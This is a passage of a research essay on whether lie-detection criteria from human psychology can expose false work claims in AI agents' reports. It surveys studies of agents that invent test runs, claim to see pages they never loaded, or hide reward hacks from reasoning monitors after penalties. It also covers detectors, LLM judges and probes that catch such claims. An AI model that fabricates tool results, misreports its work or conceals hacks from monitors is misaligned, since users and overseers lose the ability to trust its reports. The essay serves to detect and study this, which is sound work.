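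A criterion that is hard to fake may still be of little use if honest witnesses rarely meet it or raters can't recognise it. Details that an investigator can check are a more promising defence, because a liar who knows that they matter still can't make an invented detail true.

### Rewriting lies to fool a classifier

A liar may no longer need to understand the criteria, because a language model can rewrite the statement. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, compared people with a language model at rewriting statements to mislead a classifier, a program that labels statements as truthful or deceptive. They had trained the classifier on 4,542 personal stories, and it correctly labelled 78% of the stories in a separate test set.

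The people and the model received the same instructions to rewrite a true statement so that it seemed deceptive, or a deceptive one so that it seemed true. They had to preserve the meaning, write naturally and stay within 20 words of the original length. After each attempt they saw the classifier's label and its confidence. They stopped when the label changed or after ten attempts.

The model was Llama 3.3, an older open-weight model from Meta that beat two other open-weight models in a preliminary comparison. Pfründer and colleagues started with 330 sequences of attempts from people and 330 from Llama. They excluded people who failed attention checks and Llama sequences with rewrites that were too short. They asked 349 other people to judge whether the rewrites still fitted a summary of the original story, and dropped the 70 human rewrites that fitted worst. This left 223 sequences from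 people and 278 from Llama.

| Task | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie read as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truth read as a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

Llama was also faster at disguising lies. It reached its best result after an average of 2.4 attempts, compared with 4.2 for people.

Human attackers raised a statement's score on a computer measure of RM when they wanted it to seem true and lowered the score when they wanted it to seem deceptive. Llama raised the score and used fewer words about thinking in both cases, although RM would predict more of these words in a deceptive text.

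The classifier's overall accuracy fell from 100% to 48% after the human attacks and to 46% after Llama's. It started at 100% because Pfründer and colleagues used only statements that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence.

The AUC supports a slightly different conclusion. It was 0.59 after human attacks and 0.77 after Llama's. Llama made lies look much more truthful, but most still looked a little more suspicious than the true statements. The classifier failed mainly because nearly every statement now fell on the truthful side of its cut-off. Someone who knew that Llama had rewritten every statement could recover some accuracy by moving the cut-off, but this would not work if only the liars had used Llama.

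Pfründer and colleagues also asked Llama to paraphrase each statement once, without mentioning deception. The classifier then labeled 35.4% of the lies as true, compared with 53.8% after Llama's first attempt when it knew the aim. Some of the change could be regression to the mean, because the researchers had picked statements with extreme scores. But plain paraphrasing hardly changed the classifier's confidence in true statements, so much of the effect probably comes from how Llama writes.

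The experiment tested one classifier, so the results may partly reflect that program's weaknesses. They also don't show that Llama could fool a trained CBCA rater. Still, a detector that performs well on people's own words could fail badly on the same stories after a routine rewrite.

### Is an agent coached by default?

A language model writes every agent report, so there is no earlier version in a person's own words. The model's training data very probably included material on CBCA and RM, since both have a large public literature. This exposure falls short of coaching, because nobody has told the agent to use the criteria. Llama succeeded less often when it was not instructed to deceive, which suggests that the aim to deceive matters as well as the ability.

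In Pfründer and colleagues' experiment, participants saw a score after each rewrite and adjusted the next one. Reinforcement learning coaches a model in a similar way, over far more attempts, when a grader scores its final reports. If the grader gives higher scores to reports with exact figures and a modest caveat, the model will tend to include both more often, even when it reports work it didn't do. This can happen without any knowledge of psychology or intention to deceive.

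However, graders may dislike the features that psychologists count as signs of truth. If they distrust superfluous details and corrections as much as Maier and colleagues' participants did, training will remove these features from honest reports as well as false ones. The criteria would then fail because honest agents had stopped meeting them, rather than because liars had learned to meet them, as human liars can.

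Even if coaching is rare among human liars, who seek it individually, its equivalent could be common among AI agents because every copy of a model has been through the same training. If that training has taught the model to write convincing false reports, the problem will affect all its users.

Google has described a case in which training changed what a model wrote without improving what it did. A penalty for reward hacks, which earn a high score without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). Written reasoning can be incomplete even without such a penalty, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) discusses.

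Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives results for a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so a monitor that counted them would have recorded a large improvement. But features typical of hacks became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

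If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end, so its reasoning was still useful as evidence, though less so than before. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the most likely cause of the decline.

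The comparison with false work claims is imperfect. Google measured whether models left shortcuts out of their private reasoning, whereas a false work claim is a positive statement to the user. The penalty discouraged one kind of content, while ordinary approval may reward many features of a report, including honest ones. Google also did not measure credibility criteria, so we can't use its figures to estimate how often a trained agent would fake them.

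In one respect, though, the final report is more exposed to penalties than the reasoning is. The penalty reached the reasoning by accident, and Dragan and Popa give the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes there. Graders normally read the final report because they are supposed to assess it. A detector based on credibility criteria would face the same risk if a company used its score in training. The model could learn to lower the score by changing its wording, and the detector would then flag fewer false claims even if the agent was making just as many.

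## Which criteria carry over to an agent's report?

A credibility criterion can help with agents only if their reports contain some equivalent of it and there is a reason for it to appear more in true reports than in false ones. Psychologists expect this difference in witnesses' accounts because liars find some features hard to invent and avoid others that they think look suspicious, but neither has to be true of a language model.

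Most of the criteria have an obvious equivalent. The examples in this table assume a coding agent that is reporting on its tests:

| Criterion | Equivalent in a report | Why it should work in people | Does the reason hold for a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of detail | Counts, durations, names of tests | Hard to invent, and liars keep stories simple | Mostly not |
| Context | File paths, times, version numbers | Hard to invent | No |
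| Quoted output | Lines from a tool result | Hard to invent | No |
| Unexpected complications | A first run that failed | Hard to invent, and seems suspicious | Possibly |
| Admitted gaps | "I did not test on Windows" | Liars think it looks bad | Depends on training |
| Self-correction | "I blamed my change, but that was wrong" | Liars think it looks bad | Doubtful |
| Feelings | "I was surprised that it passed" | Real events leave feelings in memory | No good evidence |

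### Detail without experience

A witness who invents an event has to think up the details, while a truthful one only has to remember them. These two tasks are much more alike for an agent, which produces all its text by predicting what is likely to come next. It can copy a test result from its context if it ran the tests, or generate a plausible one if it didn't.

Researchers already use this ability to train agents. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses a free model with only 8 billion parameters to simulate the tools. It prompts the model to return results that look real and contain "concrete, specific data". The Qwen team at Alibaba trained two models for *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) on more than 10 million recorded interactions to predict what a terminal, browser or phone would show next. In one instruction, a software package downloads normally but fails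 to unpack because the disk is full. The simulated machine must then still list the downloaded file and report a full disk. A human liar would find it quite hard to keep such a complication consistent.

The Qwen models had special training and invented failures when asked to. Their output shows that a model can write convincing complications, but not that an ordinary agent will do so unprompted when it has skipped its work.

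Context is even easier to supply, because an agent can get much of it without doing the work. A coding agent can take file names from a directory listing and invent actions involving those files. Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, describes something similar in a book of 366 first-person anecdotes that language models had written about her life. The models had a template, two sample entries with some personal facts, and a quotation for each day. A language model then checked each anecdote against her memoirs, talks and other writing. It could confirm only 12, and in 227 it found a real person or setting in an invented scene.

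Some of the 354 unconfirmed anecdotes may be true but unrecorded, and the records contradicted only 19. The book is also a single case. Other raters who checked samples confirmed the high failure rate but often disagreed about the type of failure. Still, the book shows that an anecdote can include accurate names and places even when nobody can confirm the event.

In human lie detection, details about time are the best single RM criterion, with an effect size of 0.51 in the meta-analysis that Vrij and colleagues cite. There is little reason to expect them to work as well on an agent's report, because an agent can write "at 14:32" whether or not anything happened then.

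#### The browser agent that saw a page

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example from tests by the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes. A browser agent had to book flights on a test website and add them to a calendar. The agent needed to take a snapshot to see how a page had changed, and the snapshot returned a description of the page.

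The agent clicked "Pay", and the tool returned an instruction to take a snapshot. The agent waited instead, then said it could see a message that the payment was complete. The next snapshot still showed the payment form. The agent clicked something else, waited again without taking a snapshot, and said it could see the reservation details page. It then created two calendar events with a reservation number, flight numbers, times and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete.

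A rater using RM would count the things the agent "saw" as visual details and the flight times as context, and a rater using CBCA would add a point for the quoted payment message. However, the agent reported no complications. It described what a booking site normally shows after a successful payment, whereas a true account would have mentioned that the payment form was still there. If false reports tend to describe the usual course of events, complications could still help to separate them from true ones. One example can't show that false reports have this tendency, and Baek and colleagues don't report how often this kind of claim occurred.

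### Real details attached to the wrong claim

An agent can also support a false claim with details from work it really did. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors, and filtered the output to one line: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean", but the line showed only that Biome had run and changed nothing. A later check found a formatting error. Another agent reported that its latest fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check, but that check had tested an older version.

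*Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, distinguishes numbers that no experiment produced from real numbers that the agent credited to the wrong experiment, measurement or run. A misattributed number is as specific as a genuine result. RM has the same difficulty with a witness who describes last year's theft as yesterday's. In both cases the details come from a real event, so no criterion that relies on details being hard to invent can detect the error.

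### Can a model tell what it wrote from what it read?

When the browser agent wrote to its user, its context contained its own earlier statement that it could see the reservation page. If the agent treated that statement as something the browser had returned, it would have repeated a false observation without inventing anything new. It is therefore important to know how well models track where information came from.

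In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) used word pairs to test whether models could identify where a word came from. In half the trials, the user supplied both words and the model had to repeat the second. In the other half, the user supplied only the first word and the model made up the second. The model then had to say whether the second word had come from the user or from itself. The six models were four versions of Google's Gemma 3 and two of Meta's Llama models.

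When the question followed directly, every model recognised all of its own words. Accuracy on the user's words ranged from about 48% to 100%, and many errors came from trials where the model had failed to repeat the word properly.

In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about where the words came from. Some also received feedback on their answers. The average results after this delay were:

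| Condition | User's words identified correctly | Model's own words identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.34% | 38.46% |
| Feedback | 56.50% | 56.68% |
| Both conditions combined | 66.42% | 47.57% |

Ranjan and colleagues see a parallel with human memory, in which perceived events leave richer traces than imagined ones. But the models may simply have preferred to answer "from the user". Without feedback, one version of Gemma gave that answer for all its own words in 376 of 400 runs. A model that always gives that answer will get all the user's words right and all its own wrong, without telling them apart. The two no-feedback scores average 57%, and guessing would give 50%.

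The researchers also calculated a measure of discrimination that accounts for this preference. Without feedback, most of the models scored close to zero, but Llama 3.3 scored about 2 on the shorter lists, so not all language models have this weakness.

For an agent, the dangerous error is to mistake its own text for a tool result. An agent that did this would be more like a witness with a false memory than a liar, and we can't expect the criteria to detect false memories. But the experiment tested six open-weight models that are well behind the current best, and it used single words rather than tool results. Software usually labels tool results, which should make their source easier to identify than that of a word in a list. On the other hand, an agent's run can be far longer than 20 word pairs. So we can't infer much from the percentages about how often agents make this error.

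Other research suggests that models carry some information about the source of a text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models trained as assistants predicted the next word with more certainty when continuing their own text than another model's. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can partly distinguish output they intended from output they didn't by checking their earlier internal states.

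Someone who has only the final report can't see these internal signals, and the model may not put them into words. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) tested 19 open-weight models by replacing each "the" in their answers with an unrelated word as they wrote. Each model became less certain, on average, of what came next. Yet the share of replies that remarked on the odd word ranged from 1% to 46%, and fewer than 0.1% said that a word had been replaced.

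Some models explained the odd word by describing an event that never happened. After the software inserted "Rowboat" into an answer, one model apologised and said it had meant to write "That's all!" The model had made no such slip, but its apology looks like a spontaneous correction.

### Do models avoid what liars avoid?

Vrij and colleagues give several reasons why liars often keep their stories simple. Extra details give investigators more to check, and a simple story is easier to repeat in a later interview without contradictions. Liars also have less attention for the story because they are busy controlling their behaviour and watching the interviewer.

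An agent has no facial expression to control, and its earlier messages are usually still in its context if the user asks again. The risk of being checked could matter if training had penalised invented details. But *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that many tool-use tests score how well an agent plans, calls its tools and answers, without checking whether it reports a tool's failure truthfully. If a tool fails and the answer is wrong, an agent gets the same score on these tests for inventing the tool's output as for admitting the failure. Training scored this way would give it no reason to keep a false report simple.

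Unlike most truthful witnesses, honest agents have a reason to write short reports, because users and developers often tell them to be brief. An agent with two lines for its report may leave out a failed first run. A detector that treated missing detail as suspicious could flag honest reports written for users who like short answers.

#### Admitted gaps

Whether an agent admits a gap in its work seems to depend heavily on the model. In the incomplete reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied, Claude Opus 5 admitted leaving files unread in 25 of 61 cases, or 41%. GPT-5.6-luna did so in 3 of 78, or 4%. A model's training can encourage or discourage admissions, so a report that admits no gap is stronger evidence of complete work from some models than from others.

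Failing to admit a gap is weak evidence that a report is false, because an agent that finished its work has no gap to admit. Across all 1,140 runs in OverclaimBench, 36% of reports falsely claimed a full review. Excluding the 152 reports that admitted a gap raises the figure only to 41%.

An admission can still be very useful for its content. When an agent writes "I did not run the tests", the user learns exactly what they need to know, whereas a witness who can't remember the thief's clothes has not told us whether there was a theft. But if the agent admits something else, such as not testing on Windows, the user learns little about whether it ran the tests it claims to have run.

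Agents sometimes don't report a gap they have already identified. In another case from Baek and colleagues, an agent noted in its reasoning that it couldn't attach the staff handbook to a welcome email, then wrote in the email that the handbook was attached. A person might do this to avoid embarrassment, but the agent may simply have written what such emails usually contain.

#### Corrections and feelings

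Witnesses correct themselves as they speak, whereas an agent writes its final report after the work is over. An honest agent can leave out its earlier mistakes, so a report without corrections is not suspicious. An agent may also correct itself only when someone asks. One agent that Yang and colleagues studied added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14. It recounted when the user asked how the number had grown so much.

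Mentions of feelings are no more promising as a criterion. The browser agent began both of its false observations with "Perfect!", and it could have written the same word after a real booking. Whether or not models have feelings, nobody has shown that they mention feelings more often after doing the work than after inventing it. Even among people, would-be liars expect that describing feelings will make them more believable.

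### Two test reports with the same score

Here are two hypothetical reports from coding agents. Each agent had to fix a rounding error in a billing program and run the tests. Both reports mention a flaky test, one that sometimes fails even though the code has not changed.

Report A:

> I fixed the rounding error in billing/invoice.py and ran the full test suite at 14:32. The result was "141 passed, 1 failed in 38.2s". The failure was test_retry_timeout. I first blamed my change, but that was wrong, because this test never touches invoices. A second run gave "142 passed in 37.6s", so the test is flaky. I have not tested on Windows.

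Report B:

> I fixed the rounding error in billing/invoice.py. I started all the tests at 14:32 and got "141 passed, 1 failed in 38.2s". I thought the fix had broken test_retry_timeout, but I was wrong. That test is just flaky and has nothing to do with invoices. I ran all the tests again and got "142 passed in 37.6s". I haven't tested on Windows yet.

On the 0-to-2 scale used earlier for the stolen phone, a rater might score them like this:

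| Criterion | Evidence in both reports | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of detail | Test counts, durations, a named test | 2 | 2 |
| Context | The file path and the time | 2 | 2 |
| Quoted output | Two lines of test results | 2 | 2 |
| Unexpected complications | The first run fails | 2 | 2 |
| Admitted gaps | No test on Windows | 1 | 1 |
| Self-correction | The agent first blamed its own change | 1 | 1 |
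| Feelings | None | 0 | 0 |
| Total (of 14) | | 10 | 10 |

The transcripts show what each agent did:

| Step | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Edited billing/invoice.py | Yes | Yes |
| Listed the tests without running them | No | Yes, 142 tests |
| Ran the tests for the first time | 141 passed, 1 failed in 38.2s | Never |
| Ran the tests again | 142 passed in 37.6s | Never |

Report A is true. Agent B got the number of tests and their names from the list and invented both runs. Some statements in its report are true, including the one about Windows. Running the tests now might not expose the invention, because the fix could be good and all 142 tests could pass. That would show that the code passes the tests, but not that agent B ever ran them.

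The scores tie because the example was written that way, so it doesn't show how often real reports would tie. The criteria would fail on invented reports written this carefully, but many false reports may be much plainer. We would have to compare real reports to learn how common each kind is.

### Which criteria are still worth testing?

Unexpected complications are the most promising criterion. Models can invent them, but an agent that reports work it skipped may only describe how such work usually goes. A researcher could give agents tasks in which one test always fails on its first run. Raters who didn't know about this failure would score the final reports for complications of any kind. The criterion would work if agents that ran the tests usually mentioned a problem and agents that skipped them usually didn't. It would fail if agents that ran the tests left the problem out to save space,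 or if the others made up problems.

Admitted gaps are worth testing as a narrower criterion, in which raters look for a statement of how much of the work the agent did, such as "74 of 240 files", and ignore general caveats. The score should also account for which model wrote the report, since some models admit gaps far more often than others.

It may help to compare the quantity of detail across claims within one report. If an agent gives exact results for three checks and writes only "all tests pass" about a fourth, the difference can't be due to the model or to a general instruction to be brief. Experts who assess witnesses similarly compare a statement with what that particular person could have invented. File paths, clock times, corrections and feelings are lower priorities because it is hard to see why true reports would contain more of them than false ones.

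Any such test needs a way to identify false reports without relying on their wording. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) counts a run as fabricated if the logs contain no tool output but the answer claims an action or result that depends on a tool. Coding agents nearly always have some tool output, so researchers would have to apply this rule to each claim separately. The same study ran 80 tasks with both simulated and real tools to see whether simulation affected how often models fabricated results. A test of credibility criteria should also compare the two, because simulated tools may lack the odd details that real ones produce.

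Yang and colleagues suggest another useful design, in which researchers compare three reports on the same record of work. One overstates the work, one describes it accurately, and one hedges so much that it withdraws claims the record supports. A score that only counts admitted gaps would rank the third report highest, although the second is more useful. Researchers should also check that the criteria do better than a word count, and test them on models that weren't used to choose them.

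A study needs about 63 true reports and 63 false ones to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level. The reports should come from different tasks, because twenty runs of one task may all fail in the same way. If 2% of reports in ordinary work contain a false claim of the relevant kind, finding 63 such reports would mean checking about 3,150 against their transcripts.

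## How well does the wording of a report reveal false claims?

No published study appears to have scored agents' final reports with CBCA or RM. Pfründer and colleagues measured RM features, but in human stories that a language model had reworded. A direct test could use OverclaimBench, for which Smyth and colleagues collected 409 reports that falsely claim a full review and 366 from agents that touched every file.

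In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested whether theories of lying help language models judge human statements. They built seven systems, each of which could look up passages from the main papers on one theory before giving a verdict. One theory was the Verifiability Approach, and another, "details and complications", relies on two features that also appear in CBCA. Four language models judged 700 statements, including courtroom testimony, hotel reviews and interviews about cheating. The models were right 54.5% of the time with the theories and 54.6% without them.

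Reading about lie detection changed how often models called statements truthful but did not make them more accurate. Models using the Verifiability Approach called only 32.2% of statements truthful, compared with 88.1% for models using truth-default theory, which holds that people normally assume honesty. These models looked up passages on lie detection, and a model that instead scored each statement criterion by criterion might perform better.

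Researchers who work on agents have instead mostly trained a program to find its own patterns in labelled runs or asked an LLM judge for a verdict.

### Word patterns in customer service

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analysed 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a public test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. In a typical false success, the agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way to their card, but the database has no record of one. The test software compares the final state of the database with what the task required, so the agent's wording can't affect the result. By this measure, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed.

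Advani then sorted the failures by searching each closing message for two lists of phrases. One list contained claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set". The other contained admissions of failure and handovers, such as "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human". Messages with only claims counted as false successes (616), and messages with only admissions or handovers counted as honest failures (753). Advani classed the other 361, which had both or neither, as ambiguous. Human labels agreed with this sorting for 91.5% of the 200 messages checked from the first two groups.

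False successes made up 36% of failures and 6% of all runs. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Advani found that in this reasoning, the model tended to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The share was 45% for the airline and 47% for the shop but only 3% for the telecom company, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Such checks may have prevented false claims, but Advani offers this only as a hypothesis because just one domain allowed them.

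Advani trained three detectors to separate the 616 false successes from the 8,146 true ones. Two of them counted words and two-word phrases, giving more weight to those that appear in few runs. One of these added up the weighted counts (logistic regression), and the other combined many small decision trees (XGBoost). The third was DeBERTa, a small language model trained for the task. Their AUCs depended heavily on how much the test runs differed from the training runs:

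| Test runs | Logistic regression | XGBoost | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample of the same collection | 0.913 | 0.940 | 0.933 |
| From a new family of models | 0.904 | 0.913 | 0.895 |
| On new tasks | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| From the shop after training on the airline, or the reverse | 0.696 | 0.665 | 0.660 |

The detectors worked well on new models but much less well on new subject matter. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised logistic regression's score from about 0.69 to 0.83 but lowered XGBoost's. A company could therefore adapt the logistic regression detector to its own runs.

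### What the detectors learned

Some of the performance on new tasks may be unrelated to how agents word false claims. Only 15 of the 616 false successes came from the telecom company, compared with 3,608 of the 8,146 true ones. A detector that recognised telecom vocabulary, labelled those runs true and scored all other runs as equally likely to be false would have an AUC of 0.71 on the whole collection. This shortcut was not available for the last row of the table because that row covers only the airline and the shop.

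The detector could also do fairly well by partly reconstructing the rule that produced the labels. That rule never counts a closing message containing "I cannot" as a false success, but a true success can contain the phrase, for example when company policy requires the agent to refuse a request. "I cannot" and "to a human" are among the eight phrases most useful to XGBoost. The top three are "has been", "successfully" and "been successfully", all of which match the list of claims.

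Advani tried three controls for this risk. One removed the 30 most useful phrases, which lowered the AUC only from 0.940 to 0.939. But those phrases accounted for just 22% of the total importance, and more than 1,800 others also contributed, so there were probably many close variants left.

Another control left out the closing message. A detector trained on the rest of the run reached 0.924, compared with 0.934 for one trained on the closing message alone. This is better evidence because it shows that the phrase lists can't be the only source of the signal. However, these figures are close to those for random samples, where runs of the same task can appear in both training and testing, so a detector can do well by recognising tasks that agents often fail. The result also suggests that the closing message added little to what was already in the rest of the run.

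The third control used another benchmark, AppWorld, in which agents operate simulated apps such as email, payments and shopping. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" in a database, so no phrase list is needed. The detector had an AUC of 0.95 on new tasks, but it used the sequence of commands rather than any wording. False successes tended to contain many commands that looked up data and few that changed anything.

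The AppWorld detector also had an easier task. It separated 1,425 failed runs marked "success" from 454 failed runs marked "fail". The test counts add up to these 1,879 runs, so it apparently never had to recognise a true success. Advani's totals imply that another 589 runs of the same kind were marked "success" and succeeded. A user can already separate the two groups of failures perfectly by checking whether the agent wrote "success" or "fail" in the database. The user needs to know which of the runs marked "success" failed, and the 0.95 doesn't measure how well the detector can identify them.

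#### Catching false successes by reviewing one run in ten

Advani suggests that people review the runs the detector scores as most suspicious. Reviewing the top 10% would catch 72% of false successes with a precision of 50%, whereas the best LLM judge would catch 13%. Both figures need adjusting.

The 72% is probably too high for new tasks. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, it corresponds to an AUC of about 0.94, which matches the random sample. The judge's 13% is too low for a fair comparison because its test set contained far more false successes. They made up about 45% of that set, so even a perfect judge could have caught only 22% of them by flagging a tenth of the runs. The estimates below put all the detectors on the same footing, with false successes at 7% of runs and one run in ten flagged:

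| Detector | AUC | False successes caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns, random sample | 0.94 | 72% | 50% |
| Word patterns, new tasks | 0.83 | 46% | 32% |
| Word patterns, new domain | 0.70 | 27% | 19% |
| Best LLM judge | 0.64 | 21% | 14% |

On new tasks, the word-pattern detector would still catch about twice as many false successes as the judge. It takes about a thousandth of a second per run, compared with roughly four seconds for the judge, so checking every run would take very little computing time. Combining the two methods' scores raised the AUC from 0.834 to 0.855, which suggests they partly complement each other. The detector looks useful as a fast filter for a company with plenty of labelled runs.

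#### Rewriting honest failures

In another test, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures to confidently report success, without changing the tool calls. For example, it replaced a statement that a refund needed manual approval with a claim that the refund had gone through.

The detector flagged 10 of the 50 rewritten runs. Advani reports this 20% as a measure of how vulnerable the detector is to rewriting, but the result is more worrying than that suggests because every rewritten run is a false success. The detector should have flagged all 50, but it missed 40.

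There are two likely reasons. GPT-4o may phrase its claims differently from the agents in the training data. The detector had trained only on false and true successes, so the remaining text of an honest failure may have been unlike those examples. Either way, adding a false claim was usually not enough to trigger a flag. The detector had learned to recognize false successes in one collection of runs, which is much narrower than recognizing invented claims in general. None of its most useful phrases concerns rich detail, complications or self-correction, so its results are also weak evidence about the credibility criteria.

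### Why LLM judges favour confident reports

Advani asked five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the agent had completed its task. Given the full run, the models had AUCs from 0.478 to 0.576. Giving Sonnet the official task description, with the list of expected actions, raised its AUC to 0.632.

The agent's closing message was part of the problem. Three of the judges rated failed runs as more likely to have failed when the agent admitted failure than when it claimed success, by 0.27 to 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was unjustified, since all these runs had failed. A judge has to compare a claim of success with the tool calls to detect that it is false, and these judges evidently did so too little. Accepting confident claims has some justification, because 82% of all tau2-bench runs succeeded, but it makes judges miss the false successes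 they are supposed to find.

Hiding the closing message improved the results for four of the five judges, so the message misled them more than it helped. Sonnet rose from 0.576 to 0.640, the best score of any judge. But the other four judges still scored no higher than 0.554 without the message, so confident wording can't fully explain their low scores. They also failed to notice from the tool calls that something had gone wrong. All five models are well behind the current best, and newer ones may do better.

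Advani reports the same weakness on AppWorld, where the best judge reached an AUC of only 0.54, but the test can't support that conclusion because every run in it had failed. A perfect judge would have answered "not completed" each time and scored 0.5.

People are also drawn to firm claims. In *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), language models rated how firmly they could defend their answers. Readers then saw pairs of deceptive answers and picked the one they would be more likely to follow. They chose the higher-rated answer in 78% of pairs. A user who reads a confident false report is therefore not much better placed than an LLM judge.

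Models can learn to exploit this preference during training. Yang and colleagues cite a case from Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that simulated tools learned to add assurances of success to the results it produced. The judge gave it higher scores, but its predictions became no more accurate. They also cite an experiment in which one fixed persuasive answer, with no information about the task, won less than 1% of comparisons. Confident language therefore seems to help only when it accompanies a plausible answer.

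#### Detail as a sign of truth

LLM judges also tend to treat specific detail as a sign of truth, as RM does. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, asked three models to label human statements as truthful or deceptive and then explain each label. They looked closely at 86 hotel reviews for which Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, had mentioned detail in its explanation:

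| What the model noticed | Its label | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little detail | Deceptive | 54 | 13 |
| Specific detail | Truthful | 12 | 7 |

Seven of the 19 reviews that the model accepted for their detail were fake, but its label was right for 77% of these 86 reviews overall and for 65% of the 1,091 reviews in which it mentioned detail. Detail was a useful sign in this material, but less reliable than the model's consistent use of it implied.

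Vagueness was a less reliable sign of deception. Among people's descriptions of someone they liked or disliked, Llama found 16 vague and called them all deceptive, but 11 were true. People often speak vaguely in conversation without lying.

The models wrote these explanations after choosing the labels, so the explanations may not reflect what determined the labels. But if judges also prefer detail in agents' reports, an invented "141 passed, 1 failed in 38.2s" will look more credible than an honest "tests pass". Those judges could then perform worse than judges that ignore detail.

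### Judges that see the task and the files

In Advani's tests, judges performed badly even when they could see the whole run. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) got better results from judges that saw much less. They ran three small open-weight models on the impossible tasks designed by Guo and colleagues, such as answering questions about a file the agent couldn't open, and on similar tasks that could be completed. In 940 of the 3,210 usable runs, the agent's report implied success on an impossible task without disclosing the problem.

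Two LLM judges, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, rated how misleading each report was. In one condition they saw the final answer, the task and the files, but no transcript. In another they also saw the full transcript. Xu and colleagues compared them with a probe, a simple statistical formula that reads numbers from inside the agent's model as it works. The AUCs were:

| Detector and evidence | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
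|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini: answer, task, files | 0.804 | 0.793 | 0.780 |
| GPT-4o-mini: the same plus transcript | 0.806 | 0.723 | 0.787 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2: answer, task, files | 0.761 | 0.785 | 0.781 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2: the same plus transcript | 0.844 | 0.806 | 0.838 |
| Probe of internal states | 0.923 | 0.909 | 0.934 |

The full transcript added 0.02 to 0.08 for DeepSeek but did not help GPT-4o-mini, and for one agent it made the results worse. Giving the judges only the last 30% of the transcript often worked about as well as giving them all of it. Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier steps contain errors and drafts that distract the judge.

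The design of the dataset could explain why the judges reached an AUC of about 0.8 without a transcript. Every misleading report came from an impossible task, while 1,431 of the 2,270 faithful ones came from possible tasks that the agent completed. Scoring reports only by whether the task was possible would give an AUC of about 0.82. The judges could often work this out from the files, for instance when the named file had nothing to do with the question, so their scores are not evidence that they picked up anything from the wording.

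The probe did better than this shortcut allows, so it must also have distinguished some misleading reports from honest admissions of failure. It remained accurate, with AUCs of about 0.90 or higher, when Xu and colleagues tested it on a style of instruction it had not trained on. But the probe reads the model's internal state just before each step, including the last, when the agent writes its report, and doesn't use the report's wording. For one model, its risk score was already high in the early steps of misleading runs, when it may be detecting that the agent is stuck rather than any plan to mislead.

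#### Correcting the report before it goes out

Xu and colleagues also used the probe to change what agents reported. If the risk score passes 0.5 during a run, the software interrupts the agent and tells it to check whether the evidence supports its progress, whether a tool failed and whether it needs to disclose a substitute source. The software repeats this check before it releases the final report, and the agent can then replace an unsupported claim with a statement of what it couldn't do. The software limits the number of checks so that the agent doesn't audit itself indefinitely.

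The table gives the share of misleading reports on impossible tasks, under three kinds of instruction:

| Agent | Instruction | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | "Don't give up!" | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Report limits honestly | 37.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | "Don't give up!" | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
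| Qwen3-8B | Report limits honestly | 33.1% | 9.8% |

The average fall was 40.6 percentage points. Both stages of the correction contributed. In a separate test with Gemma, the full method left 17.2% of reports misleading, compared with 30.7% without the checks during the run and 35.7% without the final check.

These are large improvements, but the comparison doesn't show how much the probe contributed to them. Xu and colleagues compared their method with different instructions, but not with a version that makes every agent audit its report regardless of risk. That version would be simpler and wouldn't require access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial agents don't have.

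### False claims amid real work

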